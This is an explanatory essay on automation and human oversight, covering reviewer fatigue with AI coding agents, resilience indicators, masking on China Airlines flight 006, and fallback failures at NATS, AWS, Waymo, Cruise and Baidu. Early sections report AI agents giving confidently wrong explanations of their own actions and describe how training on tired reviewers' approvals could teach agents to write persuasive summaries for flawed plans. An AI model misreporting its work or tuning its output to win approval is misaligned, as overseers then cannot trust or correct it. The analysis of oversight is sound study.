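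Some of their other adjustments were riskier. Several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These habits resemble Hollnagel's everyday rules of thumb. Practice varied widely. One developer approved every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

The interviews also bear on the other conditions for a rescue. One developer spent a long time working out how to make a very small change, something like a font size, because the agent had written the code. Another said that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that the wrong ones sounded as confident as the right ones. A third had the authority to stop an agent but found that correcting it halfway through a job didn't work, so the only option was to stop it and start again.

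These interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed. An experiment could measure this by giving developers code with known errors and varying how much of it an agent had written.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say people who keep approving an agent's requests stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the knowledge to judge it. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them.

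Companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent, which creates a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are flawed, and reviewers approve all the good ones. If alert reviewers also approve 20 flawed plans, about 2 percent of the approved plans are flawed. If tired reviewers approve 80, about 8 percent are. A company that treats every approval as a success then rewards four times as many flawed plans when its reviewers are tired. Over time, it may also train the agent to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

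This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. Their evidence that using AI weakens the mind is also indirect, and includes self-reports and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is a different task from checking an agent's work, and weaker connectivity doesn't show that anyone became worse at catching errors.

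Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks for approval only when a decision needs human judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
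| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them |

Most of these remedies support skill or attention. Regular unassisted work resembles Bainbridge's period of hands-on control, and asking for fewer approvals should help people take each one seriously. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the remedies, and they acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

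Planted errors are the most interesting of the remedies because they would let a company measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If an agent makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 plans, a reviewer who reads 200 plans a day sees one about every five days. Planting an error in 1 of every 50 plans would give the reviewer four a day, so the company could measure the catch rate about 20 times as fast. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that problem by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and revealing each one straight after the decision. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might also use the results to judge employees' performance, which would give reviewers a reason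 to reject too much.

They also discuss three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People do seem to adapt at least partly, since the developers divided their work into small pieces. But treating a plan as proof of what an agent did is also an adaptation, and it weakens oversight.

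Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and records would help, but argue that they would not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong or persuade people too easily, and no display cures fatigue. In the Lion Air crash, a working message about the sensors would have given the pilots valuable information, but they were already dealing with several warnings and an unfinished checklist.

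The last objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once developers have trained them to pursue the right goals. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that such training works, and that training on people's preferences can't guarantee the right goals if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers to correct ones. This is a good reason to keep checking agents now, but it doesn't show that the person using the agent should do all the checking. Bainbridge had already assigned the search for rare faults to automatic alarms, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

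## Monitoring: watching the margin as well as the failures

Automatic checks can do some of the watching that people do badly, but somebody still has to decide what to watch. Hollnagel calls this monitoring, and treats it as one of four abilities an organisation needs to keep working in both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, defines them roughly like this:

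- **Responding** is knowing what to do about an event and being able to do it in time.
- **Monitoring** is noticing changes, inside or outside the organisation, that could soon affect its work.
- **Anticipating** is considering developments further ahead, such as new technology or legislation.
- **Learning** is drawing the right lessons from experience and changing behaviour as a result.

The right balance of abilities depends on the work. A fire brigade needs to respond well more than it needs to anticipate, though Hollnagel thinks every organisation needs some of each. He also judges, without giving figures, that all organisations put some effort into responding but few keep up their monitoring after a long stable period.

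Accident counts are of little use for monitoring because they change only after the harm is done. Hollnagel wants leading indicators, which change beforehand, but he warns that people who don't understand how their organisation works may choose them because of a spurious correlation. Suppose a ward makes fewer drug errors in months when more nurses attend safety training. Both may happen because the ward has enough nurses in those months. If so, sending nurses from a short-staffed ward to more training could lead to more errors.

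### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is a questionnaire for rating the four abilities. An organisation adapts his general questions to its own work, and people who know the work rate each item on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". A chart of the results shows where the organisation is strong or weak. *Measurement of resilience potential*, a paper on emergency departments, counts 39 topics and 64 questions in the general version.

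Hollnagel lists ten items for the ability to respond. They include which events the organisation has prepared for, what triggers a response, how soon the full response is available, and how long people can sustain it. A manager could easily read years of incident reports without finding this information.

The ratings are still opinions. *Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* notes that the grid measures the potential for resilience, not resilience itself. Answers also depend on who gives them. In *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant personnel*, staff believed that written procedures could deal with any anomaly, so the researchers had to narrow the questions to anomalies that might lead to a severe accident. They also put the questions about learning and anticipating mainly to the people who write the procedures.

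Another weakness is that Hollnagel doesn't specify how much each ability should count. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) describes a British study with 23 questions on responding and only three on anticipating. If all 37 answers were averaged, responding would make up 62 percent of the score. The review found 12 health care studies that used the grid. All 12 identified possible improvements, but only two reported that anyone had made them. Only one used the grid more than once, although Hollnagel designed it for repeated use.

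A Danish hospital department has since used it twice, in January 2021 and February 2022, while bringing three outpatient clinics together in one place. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022), in *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*, report that the average score for responding fell from 2.82 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people answered the first time and 36 the second, and a rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that chance could explain the fall. One question may be more useful than the average because it comes close to measuring the margin, the capacity to adapt that is still unused at a given moment. The question was whether staff had any flexibility in their clinic schedules, and it received the lowest of the eight scores for responding both times (2.1, then 1.9).

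### Three things to watch

An organisation that relies on automation needs to watch its outcomes, the state of the automation, and how much margin remains for the people and machines that compensate for the automation's mistakes.

Outcomes matter most, but they are often the last to change, and they become less informative as safety improves. In 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration set a goal of halving deaths per 100 million people on board commercial flights by 2025, and the industry achieved it. Fatal accidents are now so few that a safety manager can learn little from one year's count. *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that further improvement needs new approaches alongside the existing ones.

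The state of the automation includes how often it makes mistakes, whether its sensors agree, and how much it is compensating to keep conditions normal. Designers often leave the amount of compensation off the display.

### Masking: China Airlines flight 006

Automation masks a growing fault when it keeps correcting for the fault's effects until it no longer can. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage" because whatever the automation controls stays on target, so no trend appears until the situation is beyond control.

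Flight recorder data show this happening on China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer engine on the right wing lost power at about 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the wing panels that roll the aircraft. It moved them by turning the control wheel to the left, and could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees.

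| Time | Control wheel, degrees left | Share of the autopilot's limit | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7 | 31% | Tilted about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20 | 87% | Tilted about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 | 100% | Tilted about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9 | 100% | Level, rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | 22 | 96% | Tilted 23° right |

In the first 73 seconds covered by this table, the autopilot went from using less than a third of its available correction to using all of it, while the tilt of the wings changed by about one degree. The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50, when the aircraft had already rolled 64 degrees to the right. It rolled all the way over and dived, and he did not regain stable flight until about 9,500 feet. The forces broke off large parts of the tail. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

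The crew knew that the engine had failed but missed how little correction the autopilot had left. The instrument showing the aircraft's tilt looked normal at first, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in three minutes. The falling airspeed was obvious and took up most of the captain's attention. According to the NTSB, the only other sign of the worsening problem was the position of the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

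The NTSB nevertheless gave the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. This is partly fair, because the training manual called for adjusting the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot, and the instruments showed the roll to the right for most of a minute before the captain disconnected it. But a warning set to sound when the autopilot had used 80 percent of its limit would have gone off by 10:13:10, which was 48 seconds before the wings passed level and 100 seconds before the captain took over.

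### Showing the effort

On flight 006, following Bainbridge's advice to monitor for unusual changes would have meant watching the control wheel, because the autopilot was holding the wings nearly still. A useful warning about large autopilot corrections would sound only if the correction lasted for some time, because an autopilot may briefly need one in turbulence.

People's performance tends to decline gradually under pressure, which engineers have often counted as an advantage over machines. Bainbridge wants automation to fail obviously instead, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. A machine can keep working while signalling that it is compensating for something, which would reconcile her advice with David Woods's seemingly conflicting preference for systems that can stretch instead of collapsing. An autopilot that switched itself off when the engine failed would have got the captain's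 attention, but given the crew a second problem at the same time.

Crews may not respond even to an obvious fault. The NTSB mentions two landings in which crews kept using the automatic speed control even though it was holding a speed well above the one they had set. Both aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Because alarms can stop working too, Bainbridge suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. She warns that a mass of flashing red lights will only confuse the operator. If a failed pump sets off 40 alarms, for example, the system should help the operator find the pump first. She also cites Jervis and Pope's suggestion to wire the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments, so that operators don't lose them when the computer fails.

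### How does anyone know that the monitor is right?

Like the controllers in Leveson's theory of accidents, a monitor relies on a model of the process, and that model may be wrong. If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor as the automation, it may confirm the automation's mistake. Leveson also notes that engineers talk about "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought of. A monitor that checks only for known faults will miss many of them.

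A second monitor can't fully solve the problem, because somebody would have to check that one as well. But each monitor can be simpler than the one it checks. A program that checks whether a dose is safe needs a lot of medical information. A timer that sounds when the program has sent no signal for a minute needs almost none, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly. The timer will catch a program that has stopped, but not one that is running and giving wrong answers.

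The organisation has to test the monitor often with known faults to catch wrong answers, because a monitor that has failed silently looks the same as one with nothing to report. Suppose a monitor fails once in 1,000 days on average, and nobody finds out until the next test. The failure lasts, on average, half the time between tests. With a test every 30 days, the monitor is out of action for about 15 days in 1,000, or 1.5 percent of the time. A daily test cuts this to about 0.05 percent.

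A test of a warning system has to cover the whole chain from sensor to warning. Pressing a button that rings a bell shows only that the bell works. On some Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the message warning that sensor readings disagreed could not appear, and a test with two deliberately mismatched readings would have revealed this.

Tests with known faults can't show how the monitor will handle a fault nobody has imagined. Checking a random sample of the cases it passed gives some protection. A pharmacist who rereads 300 randomly chosen approved prescriptions may notice something odd without knowing in advance what to look for. If the pharmacist finds no errors, and would have recognised any, then by the rule of three we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate among approved prescriptions is below about 1 percent.

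### When people do the masking

People who correct an automated system's mistakes can hide its decline, just as the autopilot hid the engine's effect on flight 006. In a hypothetical hospital, software processes medicine orders and eleven pharmacists look for its mistakes. Each can correct ten orders a day, so together they can correct 110.

| Period | Orders mishandled per day | Wrong orders reaching patients | Rescue capacity in use | Margin left |
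|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 18% | 90 |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 55% | 50 |
| Third | 100 | 0 | 91% | 10 |

A manager who watches only outcomes will see no difference between the three periods. But if the number of mishandled orders rises by another 20, to 120, ten wrong orders a day will reach patients. Ten a day will also reach patients in the third period if two pharmacists are off sick, because the remaining nine can rescue only 90 of the 100. In the first period, nine pharmacists could be away and the other two could still rescue every mishandled order.

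The hospital also needs to monitor the software separately from the margin. Suppose the software's errors rise from 20 to 100 a day. If it has processed 10,000 orders a day throughout, its error rate has risen from 0.2 to 1 percent and somebody should repair it. But if orders have grown from 2,000 to 10,000 a day, the error rate has stayed at 1 percent. The software is no worse than before, but the hospital now has too few pharmacists for the number of orders.

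These figures are daily averages, and the actual number of mistakes varies from day to day. If mistakes occur independently and average 100 a day, more than 110 will occur on about one day in seven. With an average of 60, this will practically never happen. Some wrong orders would therefore reach patients in the third period, well before the average reached the limit.

The capacity of 110 is the hardest figure to obtain, because nobody sees the limit until the staff reach it. Managers can estimate it from staffing and the time each rescue takes, or test it in exercises with harmless planted errors. If the true capacity is 95, the hospital already has no margin in the third period. Capacity may also shrink as pharmacists get less practice at processing orders themselves.

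### Five indicators and how they mislead

The most direct indicator is the number of rescues. In the example, it rises from 20 to 100 a day while harm stays at zero. Rescues also preceded the accident on flight 006. On 15 and 18 February, crews lost power from the same engine and restored it at a lower altitude. The crews recorded both events, and mechanics worked on the engine each time, but the problem came back.

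A count of rescues is misleading if people stop reporting them. The air traffic controllers who regarded everyday adaptation as part of their job saw little reason to report it, and busy people have less time to write things down. If the pharmacists record every rescue when there are 20 a day, but only one in five when there are 100, the record will show 20 rescues a day in both periods.

Overrides, in which a person rejects the automation's decision, are easier to count because the software can log them. But managers can make the count useless by punishing people for overriding. Suppose the software makes 60 mistakes a day and pharmacists override all of them. The hospital then asks them to justify each override, and they start rejecting only the 20 most obvious mistakes. Overrides fall by two-thirds, just as they would if the software had improved, but 40 wrong orders a day now reach patients.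 A rise in overrides is ambiguous too, because pharmacists may be rejecting decisions that were right.

Workarounds show where people have had to change how they work to suit the automation. The neonatal nurses who ran pumps without a dose check, for instance, revealed gaps in the drug library. But staff may hide a workaround that breaks a rule, or stop noticing it once it becomes a habit. Observers had to count the nurses' frequent workarounds with barcode scanning, since few nurses would have reported each one. The count may also fall only because managers have made a workaround official.

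Response time and queue length become useful when cases can wait. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random and a single team deals with them one at a time. The average time from a case's arrival to its rescue is

1 / (capacity − demand).

The denominator is the margin. If the pharmacists work round the clock as one team, an order takes 1/90 of a day, or 16 minutes, in the first period, including about 13 minutes for the rescue itself. The time rises to 29 minutes in the second period and 144 in the third. The average number of orders waiting or in progress rises from 0.2 to 1.2 to 10. Both indicators give a clear but late warning, because the use of capacity rises by about the same amount at each step, while the response time increases by 13 minutes at the first step and by almost two hours at the second.

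Staff can also shorten the response time by checking less carefully. An average can hide a few very long waits, and timing may start only when somebody opens the case. A queue may be short because people have given up asking for help, or because the software deletes requests that have waited too long.

All five indicators can fall for a good reason or a bad one, so managers need at least one figure that doesn't depend on what busy staff choose to report. Rechecking a random sample of finished orders would provide one. If overrides and sampled errors both fall, the software has probably improved, but if overrides fall while sampled errors rise, the pharmacists are probably letting more mistakes through.

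### Observing ordinary flights at American Airlines

American Airlines has collected data on successful flights since 2018. SKYbrary's *Trailblazers into Safety-II* (2023) describes how observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record what crews do to keep the work going well. Members of the same team also talk informally with individual pilots about the difficulties they meet. With Hollnagel's agreement, the airline developed its own version of the four abilities. *AA Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)* (Kwasny and Kerrick, 2021) lists these as learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. Each covers several behaviours, such as asking another crew member for help.

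American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021) reports on the first 100 flights. Nearly half of the recorded behaviours were forms of coordination, most often one crew member giving another new information. The team began with 1,556 records and removed 110 that showed only compliance with standard procedures, which was sensible because following a checklist isn't an adjustment.

The observers often disagreed about how to classify what they saw. In one exercise, four of them coded the same two flight reports, and all four chose the same ability 48 percent of the time and the same specific behaviour only 27 percent. American found this agreement surprisingly high, because two of the observers had been on the team for three months or less. The two experienced observers agreed on nearly everything, so training may solve much of the problem. Until it does, an apparent change in how crews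 behave could easily come from a change of observer.

The airline's leaders were most interested in the result about the relationship between captains and first officers. Observers had noted which pilot acted first and whether that pilot was flying or monitoring at the time. The team thinks this may be one of the first objective measures of flight-deck culture at a major airline. It compared the results with data from the airline's conventional audits. The airline has also used its observations in a leadership course for captains.

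The programme shows a practical difficulty in combining Safety-I and Safety-II. Its first observers came from the audit programme, which records threats and errors, and they needed about six months to get used to looking for successful adaptation. An auditor who helped check the data thought one person couldn't make both kinds of observation on the same flight. An airline that wants both may therefore have to pay for two sets of observers.

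These records describe how crews adapt, but they don't measure the margin. The team counted about 20 behaviours per flight after splitting up some longer entries. Either a crew close to its limit or a relaxed crew with time to keep one another informed might produce that number. Observers could get closer to measuring the margin by also noting which tasks a crew postpones or drops, since people often do this when they are short of capacity.

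Observing flights in person also limits how much data an airline can collect. Aviation Week reports that a team from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA is using language-processing software to look for resilient performance in pilots' debriefings. Software could cover far more flights than a few observers can and might classify them more consistently, but only if pilots mention what they did.

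## Fallback: what takes over when the automation fails

Monitoring can warn an organisation that its automation is failing, but something then has to do the automation's job. A fallback is whatever takes over when an automated system stops or when people can no longer trust it. There are four main kinds:

| Fallback | Example | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second automatic system | A spare pump starts when the main one stops | The backup survives whatever stopped the main system | One cause disables both |
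| A safe stop | A train brakes to a halt | The system can stay safely where it stops | The stopping place is dangerous, or too many machines stop at once |
| Reduced service | A hospital postpones planned operations | Somebody can turn work away early enough | Work already on its way keeps arriving |
| Handover to people | Pharmacists process orders by hand | Enough skilled people are free in time | They come too late, or there are too few of them |

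Designers can use Bainbridge's rule about time to choose a fallback. If a failure can do harm within seconds, an automatic system should take over. If people have a few minutes, they can use practised responses. The fallback should depend on people diagnosing the problem only if the process can safely wait longer.

To apply the rule, designers have to estimate the handover time, which is how long people need to notice the failure, reach the controls, understand the problem and act. Suppose a pump stops delivering the drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and the patient is in danger after five minutes. A nurse needs half a minute to notice the alarm, one minute to reach the bed, two to find the problem and one to restart the drug by hand, so the handover takes four and a half minutes and is just fast enough. A nurse who starts from the far end of the ward and needs two minutes to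 reach the bed will be too late. A nurse with two stopped pumps will be too late for the second patient, who has to wait until the first is safe.

### A backup with the same flaw

On 28 August 2023, Britain's main air traffic control company, NATS, went through all four kinds of fallback in a few hours. Its flight-plan software works out which part of each route lies in British airspace and passes the details to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how one flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the software to fail.

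The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's filed plan, then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The filed plan did contain DVL, but there it was the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

The designers had programmed the system to disconnect itself in such a case so that controllers would never see corrupt data. It did so, and the backup took over. The backup ran the same software on the same flight plan and disconnected too. Both systems were disconnected about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

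The two systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and were in separate rooms, so a fire or a cut cable would probably have stopped only one. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the reviewers that the backup was mainly for hardware faults; it did not protect against a fault in the software.

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables a system and its backup together. Even a small share of such failures removes most of the benefit of having a backup. Suppose each of two systems fails once in every 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

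1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of demands. Now suppose that 5 percent of each system's failures have a cause that also stops the other. Shared causes alone then stop both systems in

0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

of demands, which is 50 times as often. Coincidences among the other 95 percent of failures add a little under one in a million, for a total of about 51 in a million.

A third identical system would prevent nearly all of the coincidences but none of the 50 in a million joint failures that come from shared causes. Making each system ten times as reliable would cut joint failures about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if failures were independent. Reducing the shared portion from 5 to 1 percent would cut joint failures from 51 to about 11 in a million, even if neither system became more reliable. For a software fault like the one at NATS, the shared portion is close to 100 percent,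 because two copies of a program usually do the same thing with the same input.

NATS said in its defence that the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 5 million. The system had handled roughly 3 million plans a year since entering service in 2018, so that rate would mean a failure about every 20 months. NATS's own specification was a better source of information than this record. It required the software to handle duplicate codes, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and neither company's checks caught the omission. Ordinary quality control, a Safety-I method, would have prevented the event.

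### Working by hand while the queue grows

Staff at the control centre in Swanwick could still enter flight plans by hand at seven terminals, but only at about 60 an hour instead of about 800. The controllers' system stores flight data four hours ahead, which gave them some time. However, airlines keep changing their plans, and NATS estimates that after about two hours staff can't enter the changes fast enough.

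NATS therefore had to reduce service. From 11:00 it accepted 360 flights an hour, from 12:20 only 60, and from 13:00 only 30. The limits delayed departures from Europe and nearby regions but did not affect aircraft already in the air. The combination kept people safe, as nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. But it disrupted more than 700,000 people's journeys and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

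The handover time was much longer than two hours. The engineer who knew the system in detail was on call at home because it was a public holiday. Nobody could do a full restart remotely, and the engineer took an hour and a half to arrive. Restarting didn't help, because a neighbouring system still had the Paris flight's plan at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever the two systems reconnected. The team followed its rules for seeking help, and more than three hours passed before it asked a design expert and more than four before it called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The company estimates that its engineers found the solution within 30 minutes, which was to remove that plan from the queue.

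An outage also lasts longer for the people affected than for the engineers, because unfinished work piles up. If cases arrive at a rate *a*, people handle *h* of them by hand, and the outage lasts *T* hours, the number waiting at the end is

(*a* − *h*) × *T*.

When 600 cases arrive each hour and staff handle 60 by hand, a three-hour outage leaves 540 × 3 = 1,620 cases waiting. Suppose the repaired system can process 900 an hour, roughly the peak rate at NATS. New arrivals take up 600 of those, so the backlog shrinks by 300 an hour and takes 5.4 hours to clear.

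| Change | Cases waiting after the outage | Hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,620 | 5.4 |
| Twice as many handled by hand | 1,440 | 4.8 |
| Repair one hour sooner | 1,080 | 3.6 |
| 800 arrivals an hour instead of 600 | 2,220 | 22.2 |

In this example, finishing the repair an hour sooner helps as much as quadrupling the manual capacity. The spare capacity of the repaired system matters even more. If arrivals rise by a third, recovery takes four times as long, because only 100 cases an hour of spare capacity remain. An organisation that runs its automation close to full capacity to save money will therefore recover slowly from even a short failure.

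NATS's flight limits kept many aircraft on the ground, so much of the backlog formed at airports. NATS lifted the last limit at 18:03 the same day. By then many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers did not complete their rerouted journeys until the following weekend.

### Automation that could not repair itself

The 5.4-hour figure applies only if a repaired system starts clearing its backlog at full speed. In October 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, cleared none of its backlog for a while after it came back.

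The trouble began with the automation that keeps AWS's addresses correct. Programs find its database service, DynamoDB, by looking up its address in a directory. One AWS program regularly writes a plan of the current addresses. Three copies of another program, in separate locations, apply the plans to the directory, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the copies interfered with each other late on 19 October. A slow copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a fast copy installed a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its own older one, which the fast copy's clean-up then deleted. This left the directory with no address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia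 region. None of the three copies could update the records in that state, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

Spare copies protect against a copy that stops. Here no copy stopped, and the danger came from having several that could change the same record. It is a clear example of the kind of accident that Hollnagel and Leveson both describe, in which every part keeps running and the interaction does the damage. (AWS calls the timing problem a defect, which is also fair.)

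The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers located it by 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after repairing some of the internal tools they needed. But AWS did not consider the event over until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later, so the original fault lasted for about 18 percent of the total time.

Most of the remaining time went on recovering from the backlog. Another AWS system manages the physical servers and has to renew a kind of lease on each of them every few minutes. Renewal depends on the database, so leases lapsed throughout the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew a huge number of them, which took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then at 4:14 a.m. began to hold back incoming work and restart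 selected machines. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

Next, an automatic fallback made things worse. AWS routinely checks the machines that distribute network traffic and takes any that fail out of service. That morning, new servers were going into use before their network settings had reached them, so working machines failed the check and the automation removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the healthy machines returned to service.

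Customers even had trouble reporting problems. The support site had moved to another region as planned. Its designers had set it to skip an account check if the check failed, but during the outage the check returned invalid answers instead, and the site shut out legitimate users.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's remote agents can easily handle occasional requests from a large fleet if the requests come at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights, and a large number of cars needed the same kind of help at once.

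Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and had not yet adapted them to its current size.

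A little arithmetic shows why the system can work for months and then jam. Take 800 cars and 70 agents, and let each answer take one minute. If each car needs an answer once in every two hours of driving, about seven requests come in each minute and most of the agents are idle. In a blackout, each car might need an answer after every five minutes of driving. The agents can give 70 answers a minute, so a car gets one every

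800 / 70 ≈ 11.4 minutes.

It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 6.4. The company would need at least 133 agents to avoid this, almost twice as many as it has, and they would have nothing to do on most days. (The figures are only illustrative, though not far from Waymo's own.)

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some of these were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and somebody had to retrieve it after the rest. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

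Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of them came between 6 and 8 p.m. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked fire crews and buses. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. City records leave out many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down, and the records don't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

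The layers of fallback failed for some of the same reasons. The blackout hit some of Waymo's buildings as well as the traffic lights, which is why the company had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the surge in requests from cars also slowed answers on the hotline. Police officers and firefighters needed the hotline because the agents were overloaded, and they couldn't get through for much the same reason. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. An agent who helps one car at a time may not see that another has to move first.

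Waymo has since added an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic signals, and can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. This is a much better remedy than hiring 63 more agents, because one person can answer once for all the cars. It also creates a new common cause of failure, since a mistake about the region would affect every car in it.

Waymo's robotaxis had trouble in the city again on 4 July 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge during the holiday and blocked traffic. A car waiting in gridlock can use up the energy it needs to get out of the way, and gridlock holds up many cars at once.

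### When stopping is not safe

After a failure, a driverless car should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The name is misleading because it means only that the car has come to a stable stop, which may be in a bad place. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach a better place to stop.

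*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and knocked her into the robotaxi's path.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
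| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software registers a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The Cruise car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and might have gone on for 100 feet if the wheel hadn't slipped. Remote staff connected quickly, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved. By Bainbridge's rule, the automation had to handle this alone, and it did the wrong thing. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company had designed the manoeuvre to reduce risk after a collision.

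Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them should at least need a remote worker's approval before it moves. That seems right, but Waymo's cars held up traffic at the dark traffic lights by waiting for approval. Designers can't choose one action that is safe whenever a car is unsure, because the risks of moving and waiting depend on the situation. If someone may be under the car, moving could kill them, while waiting a minute usually causes only a delay. At a dark junction, a car that can see the other traffic risks little by taking its turn, and it may block an ambulance if it waits.

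A fallback plan also has to account for how many machines may stop at once. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) adds that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, some of them on an expressway. One passenger described sitting for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides (City News Service, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Calls from the car's emergency screen kept cutting off. Police reported no injuries, but Wang mentions videos in which other vehicles had run into the stopped cars (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Stopping a hundred cars at once was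 a poor response, even if stopping may well have been right for each car on its own.

### Design rules and their cost

A backup with different software would probably not have failed on the flight plan to Paris. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but says that developing, integrating and checking a second program is expensive. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that uses a second program for flight plans.

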